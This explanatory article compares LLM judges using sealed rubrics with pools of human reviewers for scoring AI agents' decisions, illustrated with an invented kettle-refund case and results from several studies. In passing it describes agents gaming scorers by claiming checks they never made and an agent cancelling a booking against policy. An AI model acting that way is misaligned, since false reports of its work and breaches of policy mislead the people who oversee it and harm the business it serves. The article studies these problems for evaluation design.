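# Scoring AI agents' decisions: LLM judges with sealed rubrics compared with human reviewers

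## What is scored, who scores it, and what a sealed rubric is

An AI agent is a computer system that can use tools as well as write text. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to read and write. A customer-service agent can open an order record, cancel a booking or refund a payment, and a trading agent can buy shares. Companies need to know whether an agent makes good decisions, both before they release it and while it is in use, but they often have no list of right answers to check against. They can instead have a second LLM score the record of the agent's work against written criteria, called a rubric, or have a group of human reviewers read the same record and score it. Some evaluators also seal the rubric, which means they keep it from the agent, and usually from its developer, so that neither can aim for a high score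 instead of a good decision.

Scorers work on an *episode*, which is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, with its messages, its tool calls and whatever the tools returned. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, uses the word for the conversation in which an agent handles one customer request from start to finish. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, prefers "trial" for the attempt and "transcript" for its record. An episode usually holds several decisions, and in *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026) the quality of a whole run is a weighted sum over them:

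θ\* = c₁θ₁ + c₂θ₂ + … + c_Mθ_M

Here M is the number of decisions, θᵢ is 1 if decision i was correct and 0 if it was not, and cᵢ is the weight of that decision. The sum is easy to compute, but each θᵢ is harder to determine, because somebody has to say whether the decision was correct and on what grounds.

### A refund, and four ways it can go

An invented shop has a short written policy. It refunds the price of a faulty item if the customer reports the fault within 30 days of delivery and the shop has not already refunded that order, and it refuses every other claim. The shop's agent has this policy in its instructions and has tools to open order records and pay refunds. A customer writes that her kettle has stopped working. She will post it back after the agent rules on the claim, so nobody can inspect it first.

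| | Good result for the shop | Bad result for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound decision** | The agent opens the order record, finds a delivery 12 days ago and no earlier refund, and pays. The kettle comes back broken, as described. | The agent makes the same checks and pays. The parcel comes back with a brick in it. |
| **Unsound decision** | The agent pays without opening the record. The order happens to be 12 days old, and the kettle is broken. | The agent pays without opening the record. The kettle arrived five months ago, and the shop has already refunded it once. |

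The agent pays in all four cells. *Decision quality* means how good the choice was given what the agent could have known at the time. The brick does not count against the agent, since nothing in the record pointed to it, but the five-month-old delivery does, because the agent could have found it with one tool call. The same distinction applies to refusals. An agent that rightly refuses a claim on day 45 may still lose the shop a customer of ten years.

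Decision analysts have worked with this distinction for decades. Four colleagues of Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who coined the phrase "decision analysis", recount in INFORMS's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026) how the field grew out of statistical decision theory, and how the engineer Myron Tribus later helped to establish "decision quality" as a way of working in large organisations. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, call the difference between a good decision and a good outcome basic to all decision analysts. They quote Edwards, who wrote in 1984 that a decision "is therefore a bet", to be evaluated by the stakes and the odds. Their own rule is strict: information that becomes available only after the decision is irrelevant to its quality. (Their experimental subjects mostly agreed with the rule and broke it anyway.)

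They do allow outcomes an indirect role. If a judge cannot see what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision maker had reason to expect it. This argument is weaker for an agent than for a surgeon or a manager, because a scorer can read in the episode what the agent's tools returned before it acted. Outcomes also help in estimating the odds in similar future cases. If one parcel in five contained a brick, the shop ought to rewrite its policy, though the agent that followed the old one would still have decided well. According to the Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality*, consistently better decisions lead, on average, to consistently better outcomes, but a scorer judging a single refund cannot rely on that average.

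### Why a result or an answer key often cannot settle the score

How badly luck misleads a scorer depends on the odds. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) used realistic odds in 256 synthetic work tasks, and paired both good and bad decisions with both successes and failures. Each task offered two tools, one with a recorded success rate between 80 and 93% and one between 50 and 70%, and the good decision was to pick the more reliable one. At those rates, a scorer who looked only at whether the run succeeded would fail the good choice 7 to 20% of the time and pass the bad choice 50 to 70% of the time.

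In other settings the result comes too late to be useful. *ValueBlindBench* (Chang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) studies agents that allocate capital and write out their reasons. The reasons are available immediately, but the returns that might vindicate them can take months or years, and market noise makes even those returns hard to interpret. For example, an investment thesis that looks wrong for two quarters can prove right over five years.

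An answer key that lists the correct choice for each case would avoid both problems, if someone can write one. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, could not write a credible one for a set of insurance claims, because asking experts what they would choose is costly and the key then depends on which experts are asked. Helzner instead tests whether an agent's choices, taken together, respond to probabilities and stakes as expected-utility theory requires. That is a reasonable way to study a decision maker, but it does not show whether the shop should have paid for the kettle. Some tasks also have more than one right answer. *TimeSage-MT* (2026) is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for agents that analyse data over time, and its instructions to the judge describe the reference decision as one valid decision among others. Anthropic reports that one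 agent "failed" an evaluation as written but found a better solution for the user.

Even a good answer key doesn't always match human judgment. Im used tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated airline and retail customer service whose key records how the database should look at the end of each episode. In about 82% of episodes, scoring by that key agreed with careful human labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly. Im points out that a live service has no such key.

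### The rubric and its readers

A *rubric* is a written list of the criteria for scoring a decision, with the scale and weight of each. An *anchor* describes what earns a particular mark. *FinanceHarness* (2026), which covers agents that write financial research reports, scores each criterion from 0 (not addressed) through 1 (mentioned), 2 (partial) and 3 (substantive) to 4 (fully grounded). A rubric for the refund might have one criterion for the checks and another, with double weight, for whether the ruling follows from the policy and the facts. The anchors for the checks could leave out the brick and read "opened the order record and read the delivery date and refund history before deciding" at the top of the scale and "decided without opening the record" at the bottom.

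An *LLM judge* is a language model that an evaluator has prompted to score another system's work. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes rubric scoring by language models as standard practice for assessing generated text at scale. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the work being evaluated, C is the context the evaluator supplies and ŷ is the verdict. For the refund, x is the episode, and C holds the policy and the rubric. The full set of instructions, including the rubric, is the *judge prompt*. The judge has only x and C, so if the transcript omits what the order record contained, the judge must rely on the agent's account of it. The survey also covers a newer kind of judge that can use tools to fetch missing evidence.

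A *reviewer pool* is the group of people whose separate scores an evaluator combines into a human score. Pools vary in size and in what their members see. For *MSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, 11 people recruited online gave 869 pass-or-fail labels and could see the LLM judge's evidence. Im's pool was Im and one other person. Both read the airline's or shop's policy, the full transcript and the changes to the database, but saw no automatic verdicts or answer key. They labelled 120 episodes separately, then met to settle the 62 they disagreed on and wrote a justification for each settled label. A verdict like this, used to check other scorers, is called a *reference label*. Reviewers may use the same rubric as the LLM judge, which they must then also keep secret, or they may use only the policy and their own judgement.

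### False passes and false fails

A scorer makes a *false pass* when it passes an episode whose reference label is "fail", and a *false fail* when it fails an episode whose reference label is "pass". Anyone who scores refunds by their results will make both errors, giving a false pass to the careless agent whose customer turned out to be honest and a false fail to the careful agent that received a brick.

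LLM judges also give false passes for other reasons. In one of Im's episodes, a customer asked an airline agent to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel. The agent cancelled it, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the episode. Im estimates that this judge gave a false pass on task correctness in 39.9% of all episodes and a false fail in 1.8%, and agreed with humans on the other 58.4%. Humans would have failed about 43% of all episodes, so the judge passed roughly nine in ten of the episodes it should have failed. The judge was gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025. When the much stronger gpt-5.6 Sol was the judge, with no policy document in its prompt, the two error rates were nearly equal, at 13.1% and 13.2%.

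The two errors rarely do equal harm. If the shop tests an agent before release, a false pass can release a careless agent that pays without checking in thousands of conversations. A false fail sends a developer looking for a fault that is not there or, worse, leads to a retrained agent that refuses honest customers. In a live service where a person rereads every failed episode, a false fail may waste only a few minutes. Let P be the harm from a false pass and F the harm from a false fail. Per 100 episodes, the total harm is 39.9P + 1.8F with Im's small judge and 7.0P + 11.2F with scoring by the answer key. The judge is less harmful only where F is more than three and a half times P. The judging program in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) treats any unreadable verdict as a fail, on the ground that this is "the safe direction", which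 is true for an evaluator who mostly fears false passes.

### Sealed from whom, and for how long

A *sealed rubric* is one that the evaluator hides from the agent being tested, and usually from its developer, at least until scoring is over. People use the term loosely, so calling a rubric sealed means little unless readers know who cannot see it.

Sealing the rubric from the agent is easiest. The agent sees the task and the refund policy, but the criteria stay out of its instructions and any file it can open. *Relic* (2026) does this for software work. It puts the requirements the agent can see in one folder and keeps further requirements and a hidden set of tests for the evaluator only. Sealing the rubric from the developer is harder and matters more, because a developer who has read it can adjust the agent to it over many versions, even if the agent never sees it. The rubric can also be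 sealed from the public, since text on the open web can end up in the training data of later models. Finally, it can be exposed to the maker of the judge model. An evaluator who rents a judge over the internet sends that company the whole judge prompt with every call, and the same company may also have built the agent.

How long a rubric must stay sealed also depends on whom it is sealed from. If an agent forgets everything between episodes, the rubric needs to stay hidden from it only until its final action. Agents that write themselves lessons from past runs, like those in Nakayashiki's study, could carry what they learn from feedback into the next episode, so the seal may need to last across episodes. The evaluator must keep the rubric from developers for as long as they plan to reuse it, and can't reseal it once it has been published.

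An evaluator can fix a rubric without hiding it. Nakayashiki froze the study's protocol and deposited it in public, with a timestamp, before the main run, so readers can check that nobody changed the rules afterwards, but anyone could have read them. Evaluators can also do both, as a later section explains. They can hide either the tasks or the rubric without hiding the other, just as a school can keep its exam questions secret but publish the marking scheme. Secret tasks stop a developer from preparing answers to particular cases, such as the kettle on day 12, while a secret rubric stops the developer from learning which features of an answer earn marks in every case. In a live service, customers bring the tasks, so the evaluator can choose to hide only the rubric.

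An evaluator can fairly hide how it marks the agent's application of the policy, but the sealed rubric should not add requirements that are missing from the policy. If the rubric deducts marks for omitting a photograph of the fault, and the policy never mentions photographs, the agent loses marks for something it could not have known, and the score no longer measures decision quality.

### The grounds of comparison

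The choice between an LLM judge with a sealed rubric and a pool of reviewers depends on five properties, including cost, repeatability and bias. Cost is the easiest to see. Im paid $5.10 in model fees for a judge with the policy in its prompt to read 2,160 episodes twice, about a quarter of a cent per episode. Repeatability is whether a scorer gives the same episode the same verdict again. A repeatable scorer can still often be wrong. Im's main judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but matched the answer key's verdict on only 56.2% of episodes. Bias is a consistent tendency to favour something other than the decision, such as the length or confidence of the agent's explanation.

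The usual test of a scorer is whether it agrees with careful human judgement. However, Chang and colleagues decline to treat expert labels as the truth about investment decisions, because experts too disagree, respond to presentation, and cannot tell good judgement from luck before the returns arrive. A human reference label is therefore only as good as the procedure behind it. The remaining property is resistance to *gaming*, which means raising the score without improving the decision. An agent that writes "I have carefully checked your order against our policy" without opening the order is gaming any scorer that gives marks for the sentence. Sealing the rubric makes it harder for an agent to tailor such claims to the scoring criteria, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the rubric rewards those claims.

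## How an LLM judge turns a rubric into a score

A language model normally doesn't retain information between requests, so a program has to build the whole judge prompt for each call, usually by filling in a template. The template includes the episode, the policy and the rubric. It can also include a reference answer if an expert has already worked out the right ruling.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, print the templates they used for each call to the judge. The template for coding agents lists the tools the agent had, then every message in the episode, then a single rubric item with its category and identification number. The judge must inspect the agent's text, its tool calls and, where available, its internal reasoning, and return the item's number, a brief explanation and the word "success" or "fail". The simpler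 template for research reports contains the question, the report and one criterion, and the judge must begin its reply with "yes" or "no" and then give a short justification.

A model writes its reply from left to right, so an explanation can shape the verdict only if it comes before it. Nearly all the judges in this study also reasoned privately before replying, which probably makes the order matter less. A program then extracts the verdict from the reply. If it can't find one after some automatic corrections, Peng and colleagues assign "yes" or "no" at random, whereas the judging program described earlier counts a fail.

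Peng and colleagues told their human annotators not to treat an agent's plan to do something as proof that it did it, and to check both the tool call and its result. An LLM judge can apply the same rule only if the template includes the tool log.

### From verdicts on criteria to one number

A judge that returns "yes" or "no" on each criterion leaves the evaluator with a list, and most evaluators want a number. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, give a formula for getting one. Their benchmark has 101 research questions, each with 20 to 43 criteria that people wrote and reviewed. The judge marks each criterion as satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0), and the score is

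S = (w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ) / (sum of the positive weights)

where mᵢ is the mark on criterion i and wᵢ is its weight, from −5 to +5. A weight of 4 or 5 in either direction makes the criterion mandatory, and smaller weights are for things that are good or bad but not decisive. Criteria with negative weights describe faults. The judge marks one as satisfied when the fault is present, and the formula then takes points away.

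Suppose the agent in the refund example opens the order record, sees that the shop has already refunded this kettle, and pays again because the customer is upset. A rubric with four criteria might score it like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the order record and read the delivery date and refund history before ruling | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Based the ruling on the policy and on what the record showed | +3 | No | 0 |
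| Told the customer the ruling clearly | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Paid a claim that the policy refuses | −5 | Yes | −5 |

The positive weights add up to 10, so the score is (5 + 2 − 5)/10 = 0.2. Without the negative criterion, the score would have been 0.7 even though the agent paid the same refund twice. Half credit for the basis of the ruling would have raised the score from 0.2 to 0.35. A perfect episode scores 1, but the score can fall below zero because the denominator leaves out the negative weights. An agent that met none of the positive criteria and paid a bad claim would get −0.5.

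The careless agent pays without opening the record and clearly tells the customer it has paid, and the claim happens to be valid. It meets only the criterion worth 2 points, so it scores 0.2, the same as the agent that opened the record and ignored what it saw. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about their own scores, where 60% could mean a dangerous gap in the core requirements or just a lack of polish. An evaluator deciding whether to release an agent would do better to fail any episode that breaks a mandatory criterion, whatever its total score, and both of these agents would then fail.

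LLM judges agree less with people when a rubric allows half marks. Sharma and colleagues compared three LLM judges with nine expert annotators on 303 research reports. They measured agreement with macro F1, which balances missed and mistaken verdicts for each possible mark and then averages over the marks (1 is perfect). It was 0.72 to 0.76 when they counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", and 0.53 to 0.57 when they kept all three marks. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity. Some of the drop would happen anyway, because two markers have more ways to differ when there are three options instead of two.

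The wording of the criteria matters as well. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, adding a few short examples to each criterion raised agreement on yes-or-no marks by 1 to 3 points out of 100. Having a language model rewrite the criteria at greater length lowered it by about 20. (Chang and colleagues' rewriting of vague anchors in *ValueBlindBench* comes up later, with the biases.)

### One episode alone, or two side by side

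Scoring one episode by itself is called *pointwise* scoring. In *pairwise* scoring, the judge sees two attempts at the same task and says which is better. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) note in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, that pairwise scoring is well studied. They add that it is of limited use when there is no second response, or when the evaluator needs a finer scale than better or worse.

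Both limits apply to the shop. In a live service each customer writes once and one agent answers, so there is no second episode to compare. And if two agents both pay the five-month-old claim, a pairwise judge can pick the more polite one without revealing that both were wrong. Comparison makes more sense before release, when a developer has run two versions of an agent on the same test cases and wants to keep one.

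Pairwise judges can use rubrics too. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses and wrote a rubric for each pair, mostly of four to six yes-or-no items. The annotators saw only the instruction, so they could not tailor the items to the response they preferred. Many of the pairs are deliberately hard to judge because the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident. Judges without a rubric picked the better response 40 to 47% of the time, which is worse than chance. Systems that wrote their own rubric and then applied it reached about 58%. Zhang and colleagues report a further gap of 27% between rubrics written by models and rubrics written by people, and having the models generate more did not close it. They attribute the gap to requirements that the instruction leaves unstated. For example, a person writing a rubric for a walking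 tour for elderly visitors would include rest breaks without being told.

This and the damage from machine rewriting in *ResearchRubrics* suggest that evaluators should be more cautious about letting an LLM write a rubric than about letting it mark with one. The case for caution is stronger when the rubric is sealed, because few people will read it and notice what is missing.

### Does the rubric or the judge determine the score?

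Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested whether exam scores depend mostly on which model does the judging. If they do, it hardly matters what the rubric contains or who can see it. Lin ran two fairly cheap models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, at three levels of reasoning effort each. All six configurations answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, then marked every set of answers three times. They also marked a blank answer sheet and, for the questions that had them, a sheet of official answers. The blank sheet got zero every time and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks, so the judges at least had the two ends of the scale right.

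Differences between answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in scores, and the choice of judge for 0.2%. The rest came from judges differing on particular answers. More reasoning effort raised the scores of one model's answers by up to 0.143 of the full score, but it changed the scores a model gave as a judge by at most 0.006. Lin also tested two much stronger models as judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and they gave nearly the same scores.

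Lin then took the rubric apart. In this study a rubric means the official answer plus any criteria and levels that the examining board had published. On twelve of the questions, Lin first removed the criteria and levels but left the official answer, and then removed the official answer as well. The measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

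reliability = V(answers) / (V(answers) + V(judges) + V(residual))

It is 1 if any judge would give the same marks and 0 if the marks depend entirely on who is judging.

| What the judge had | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

The criteria made no measurable difference once the judge had the official answer. When judges had neither the criteria nor the official answer, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks, and the judges' reasoning effort began to matter. Two questions, one in mathematics and one in civics, were largely unaffected because a judge could work out the answer itself. On questions that a judge could check only against the official answer, the score gaps between good and bad answers shrank to about a third of their former size.

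Someone scoring an agent's refunds or investments usually has criteria but no official answer. Lin did not test judges under that condition on the same questions as the other conditions. Three of the twelve questions come close, because the board published criteria for them but no answer. All three are prose essays, and the judges scored the six writers' essays within 0.04 of one another regardless of the guidance they had. Lin had no human markers, and so could not say whether the essays were that similar or the judges could not tell them apart. High reliability is also compatible with a shared mistake, because the formula would count it as agreement if all six judges liked the same wrong answer.

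How far the exam result applies to an agent's decision depends on the kind of decision. A refund is similar to the mathematics question. The policy is in the prompt and the delivery date is in the tool log, so a capable judge can work out whether the shop should have paid. But Lin's result also implies that the judge's ability matters again in that case, because the judge has to work out the answer itself. An investment is harder to judge because the right choice can't be worked out from the record.

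For a fixed set of test cases, the evaluator could have an expert write a reference answer for each claim in advance. That answer would have to say more than "pay" or "refuse", because a careless agent that pays a valid claim still gives the right ruling. It would also need to describe what the agent should have checked, at which point it begins to resemble a list of criteria.

The exam answers in Lin's study were also short, at a few hundred characters each. An agent's episode can run to tens of thousands of words, and the one line that determines whether a criterion is met may be anywhere in it.

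### How well judges check criteria in long records

Peng and colleagues built the RuVerBench benchmark to measure this. It has 2,458 items, each with an agent's output, one rubric criterion and a human label for whether the output meets it. About two thirds of the items concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens (the word fragments that models read). The rest concern full episodes of coding agents, which average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every item separately, agreed on 90.4% of them and settled the others by rechecking the evidence.

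The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of two rates: how often the judge answers "yes" when a criterion is met, and how often it answers "no" when it is not. Plain accuracy would overrate a lenient judge. The coding agents met 698 of their 843 criteria, so a judge that always answered "yes" would be right 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding episodes |
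|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators, average of two groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models come close to the human figures, which are slightly inflated because the final labels were derived from the humans' own labels. Stronger models have appeared since the study ran in spring 2026 and may do better. The choice of judge clearly matters here, since Qwen3.5-27B is within five points of the leader on research reports but fifteen points behind on coding episodes. This doesn't contradict Lin, who had official answers, short texts and no very weak judges, but it does mean that "any judge will do" is a poor rule for scoring agents.

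Judges with similar scores still make different errors. On coding episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared only about a fifth of their errors. GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while the other two were more likely to overlook a missing step. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was one of the lenient judges.

Judges commonly accepted partial evidence as if it met the whole criterion, or invented requirements that the criterion did not contain. In one example, a coding agent has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asks for a key, the agent refuses but quotes the rule. Asked whether the agent avoided quoting its instructions, the judge answers "yes", apparently because refusing was right. In another example, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed a reply in English because the user had written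 in English, although the criterion required Chinese. In the shop's case, a judge like that might pass a refund on day 45 because paying seems kind, whatever the policy says.

If a judge is right on each criterion nine times in ten, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four refund criteria right in only about 66% of episodes. One mistake on either criterion with a weight of 5 moves the final score by half the scale.

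Stricter instructions do not reliably help. Peng and colleagues told judges to say "yes" only when the agent had explicitly and completely met the criterion. On coding episodes, this raised Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6 by 9.2. An evaluator therefore has to test a judge prompt with the model that will use it, and retest it after changing models.

### One call or many

Checking 26 criteria one at a time, about the average number in *ResearchRubrics*, means sending the same record to the judge 26 times. Putting several criteria into one call costs much less. Peng and colleagues found that this did little harm for research reports, where putting four criteria in a call changed the six judges' performance by between −1.9 and +0.8 points. The losses were much larger for coding episodes. GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two criteria per call and 35.4 with five, and Kimi K2.6 lost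 20.0 with just two. The exact figures are uncertain because these tests used a fifth of the benchmark, which probably included only about thirty unmet coding criteria. The direction is fairly clear, though, since every judge did worse with four or five criteria per call.

Dev and colleagues seem at first to have found the opposite. They compared five setups for a pointwise judge on four collections of expert-graded work: school essays, long answers on biology, tasks for biology agents, and attempts to make a model produce harmful content. The simplest setup, with a single rubric in the prompt, did best, cutting the average distance from the experts' scores by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline judges. Breaking the rubric into smaller criteria did consistently worse than the simpler approaches, and so did two methods that use a model or a program to improve the prompt. Listing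 the items separately helped only occasionally, with small models or long checklists.

The two studies used the judge for different tasks, however. Dev and colleagues wanted a single score close to the one an expert gave the whole piece, and experts don't necessarily reach such a score by adding up parts. Peng and colleagues wanted the right verdict on each item. Length probably matters too, since batching did almost no harm on the shorter records. One call with the whole rubric is a reasonable start for a refund that takes ten messages, but separate calls look worth the money for an agent that has worked for hours, at least for the mandatory criteria.

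The RAND team also compared its judges with human non-experts. The best single-rubric judge matched and sometimes beat them, using less than a thousandth of the time and money. The pilot was small, and the team advises anyone building a benchmark to check the judge against experts in the field first.

Another way to spend money is to ask the same judge the same question several times and take the majority verdict. If each call is right with probability p, and the calls are independent, a majority of k votes (k odd) is right with probability

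P = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than k/2

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j votes out of k. With p = 0.7, three votes give 0.78 and five give 0.84. With p = 0.4, three votes give 0.35 and five give 0.32. Voting helps on criteria that the judge usually gets right and makes things worse on those it usually gets wrong.

The measurements match the formula. Taking five votes instead of one improved results by up to 4.3 points on coding episodes and by about 1 point at most on research reports, and further votes added little. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was 3.6 points worse with nine votes than with one. It was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and for those criteria, taking nine votes removed the few correct verdicts it had been getting by chance. Voting can help a judge whose verdicts vary between runs, but would do little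 for one like Im's main judge, which hardly ever changed its verdict.

### When the rubric is not doing its job

An evaluator can have a careful rubric and a strong judge and still get scores that owe little to the rubric. One way to find out is to ask the judge for its marks on each criterion and for an overall verdict, and see whether the marks account for the verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call this *schematic adherence*. They fit the equation

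oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + β₂fᵢ₂ + … + βₖfᵢₖ + εᵢ

where oᵢ is the overall verdict in case i, the f's are the marks on the k criteria, the β's are the weights that fit best, and εᵢ is whatever is left over. They also try a version with squares and products of the marks, in case the judge combines them in a more complicated way. The better of the two fits gives the share of the verdicts' variance that the rubric explains.

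They applied this to Arena-Hard Auto, a pairwise benchmark of 500 difficult user questions, with five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The marks left 26.2% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 44.6% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the unexplained share was 70.8% with reasoning on and around 90% with it off. The equivalent in the refund example would be a judge that marks "did not open the record" and "paid a claim that the policy refuses" and still passes the episode.

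These judges are old now, and the figures probably overstate the problem. The judge prompt told the models to consider how much each criterion should count for the kind of question being judged. A judge that therefore gave more weight to safety on a medical question and to style on a poem would look inconsistent when measured against an equation with one fixed set of weights. But 90% is probably too high for this to be the whole explanation.

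The simplest remedy is to compute the overall verdict from the marks on each criterion, as Sharma and colleagues do, instead of asking the judge for it. This doesn't fix another problem, which Feuer and colleagues found in the marks themselves. Most pairs of criteria had correlations above 0.93, so a response that scored well on style nearly always scored well on correctness too. If a judge bases all five marks on one general impression, their weighted sum still reflects only that impression. Converting the verdicts into a ranking of models hides these problems. Arena-Hard Auto converts its verdicts to ratings like those of chess players, and after the conversion the five criteria appear to explain 99.8% of the differences between models.

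In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict, from the text of a rubric criterion alone, whether an LLM judge would say that a response met it. Most of the criteria came from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by clinicians. The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet. The effect also appeared in a smaller set of criteria from *ResearchRubrics*.

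On its own this need not be a fault, because some criteria are harder to meet than others and their wording shows it. Anyone could guess, for example, that fewer responses will name the correct starting dose of a drug than will advise seeing a doctor. Bagaria and colleagues ran two further tests to address this objection. In one, a model wrote two responses to the same conversation, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge gave the right verdict on both responses in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. It gave both the same verdict in 44% and reversed the two verdicts in the rest.

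In the other test, they kept the response and reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of cases for responses from one model and 32.2% for those from another. These low rates are weaker evidence of judge error than they seem, because most of the unchanged verdicts were "no" both times, which can be correct. For example, a response that never mentions antibiotics fails both "recommends antibiotics" and "advises against antibiotics".

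The judge throughout was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the test responses, which people then reviewed. A current judge may not do as badly. The test with paired responses is easy to copy and needs no human reviewers except someone to check the pairs. The shop could take an episode in which the agent opened the order record, delete that tool call and its result, and send both versions to the judge. The verdict on the +5 criterion should change from "yes" to "no". If it stays at "yes", the judge is giving the marks for something else, perhaps the agent's statement that it has checked.

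## How a pool of human reviewers produces a score

Researchers usually test an LLM judge against human labels, so a fault in the human procedure also distorts the reported results for the judge. The evaluator first picks the reviewers and trains them on the rubric. At least two reviewers then score each episode separately, without knowing which model produced it, and the evaluator combines their scores by averaging, voting or discussion.

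### Choosing and preparing the reviewers

The choice of reviewers partly determines what the score means. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) defines human ratings relative to a population of possible raters, such as all the users in a region or all licensed radiologists. For the kettle refund, the shop could ask its senior support staff, who know how the shop means its policy to be read. Crowd workers recruited online would cost less but would know only the written policy. The shop could also ask customers, who know whether the agent treated them well but rarely see the order record. A customer whose claim the agent refused also has a stake in the verdict.

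Im labelled episodes together with a product manager from the same company who had not helped design the study. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of coding tasks rebuilt from real users' requests, used annotators with a computing degree and at least two years of software development experience. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists, chosen for their different specialisms and the different patients they treat, scored 360 chatbot replies to invented patients.

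Training can be short. The psychiatrists spent one 90-minute session going through the scales and anchors, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences. Im's annotators practised on a single episode and then froze the guideline. Shi and colleagues instead had two annotators score the same work, compared their reasons, rewrote ambiguous anchors and repeated the exercise. People who rescore items they have already discussed may remember what they agreed on, so an evaluator using this method should measure agreement on new items.

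Reviewers also need the right evidence, without anything that could sway them. Im hid the model's name, the answer key and the automatic verdicts from the annotators. Im also found that the software had cut short some tool results in the records the annotators would read, and prepared all the records again. If nobody had noticed, both annotators would have missed the same evidence and could have agreed on a wrong verdict.

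### Measuring agreement

Evaluators should measure agreement on the separate scores, before the reviewers discuss them. The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of episodes on which two reviewers give the same verdict. It is misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Two people who each pass 90% of episodes at random, without reading them, will agree on 82% (0.9² + 0.1²). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

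κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Im's two annotators had a raw agreement of 0.842 on whether the agent handled the task correctly and 0.742 on whether it complied with the policy. Those figures look fairly close, but the kappas were 0.686 and 0.306. Solving the formula for chance agreement shows why:

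p_e = (p_o − κ) / (1 − κ)

This gives 0.156/0.314 ≈ 0.50 for task correctness and 0.436/0.694 ≈ 0.63 for policy compliance. The annotators beat chance by about 34 of a possible 50 percentage points on task correctness and 11 of a possible 37 on policy compliance.

Chance agreement was higher for policy compliance because both annotators called most episodes compliant. Im's published statistics are enough to work out the counts behind them, since only one set of whole numbers fits:

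| | Stricter annotator: compliant | Stricter annotator: violation |
|---|---|---|
| **More lenient annotator: compliant** | 76 | 24 |
| **More lenient annotator: violation** | 7 | 13 |

The more lenient annotator called 100 of the 120 episodes compliant and the stricter one 83. If they had labelled at random at those rates, they would have agreed on about 69 compliant episodes and 6 violations. They actually agreed on 76 compliant episodes, only about 7 more than expected by chance.

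These labels came from a second round. In the first, raw agreement on policy compliance was 0.650 and kappa was 0.317. The annotators then met once to settle the criterion and relabelled all 120 episodes. Raw agreement rose by nine points, but kappa fell slightly because both annotators chose "compliant" more often, which raised chance agreement from 0.49 to 0.63. Im also reported *Gwet's AC1*, which has the same form as kappa but takes chance agreement to be 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "yes" labels. AC1 nearly doubled, from 0.315 to 0.595, so whether the meeting improved agreement depends on the statistic used. Im had committed before the study to reporting both, which is good practice. Publishing the four counts as well would let readers judge for themselves.

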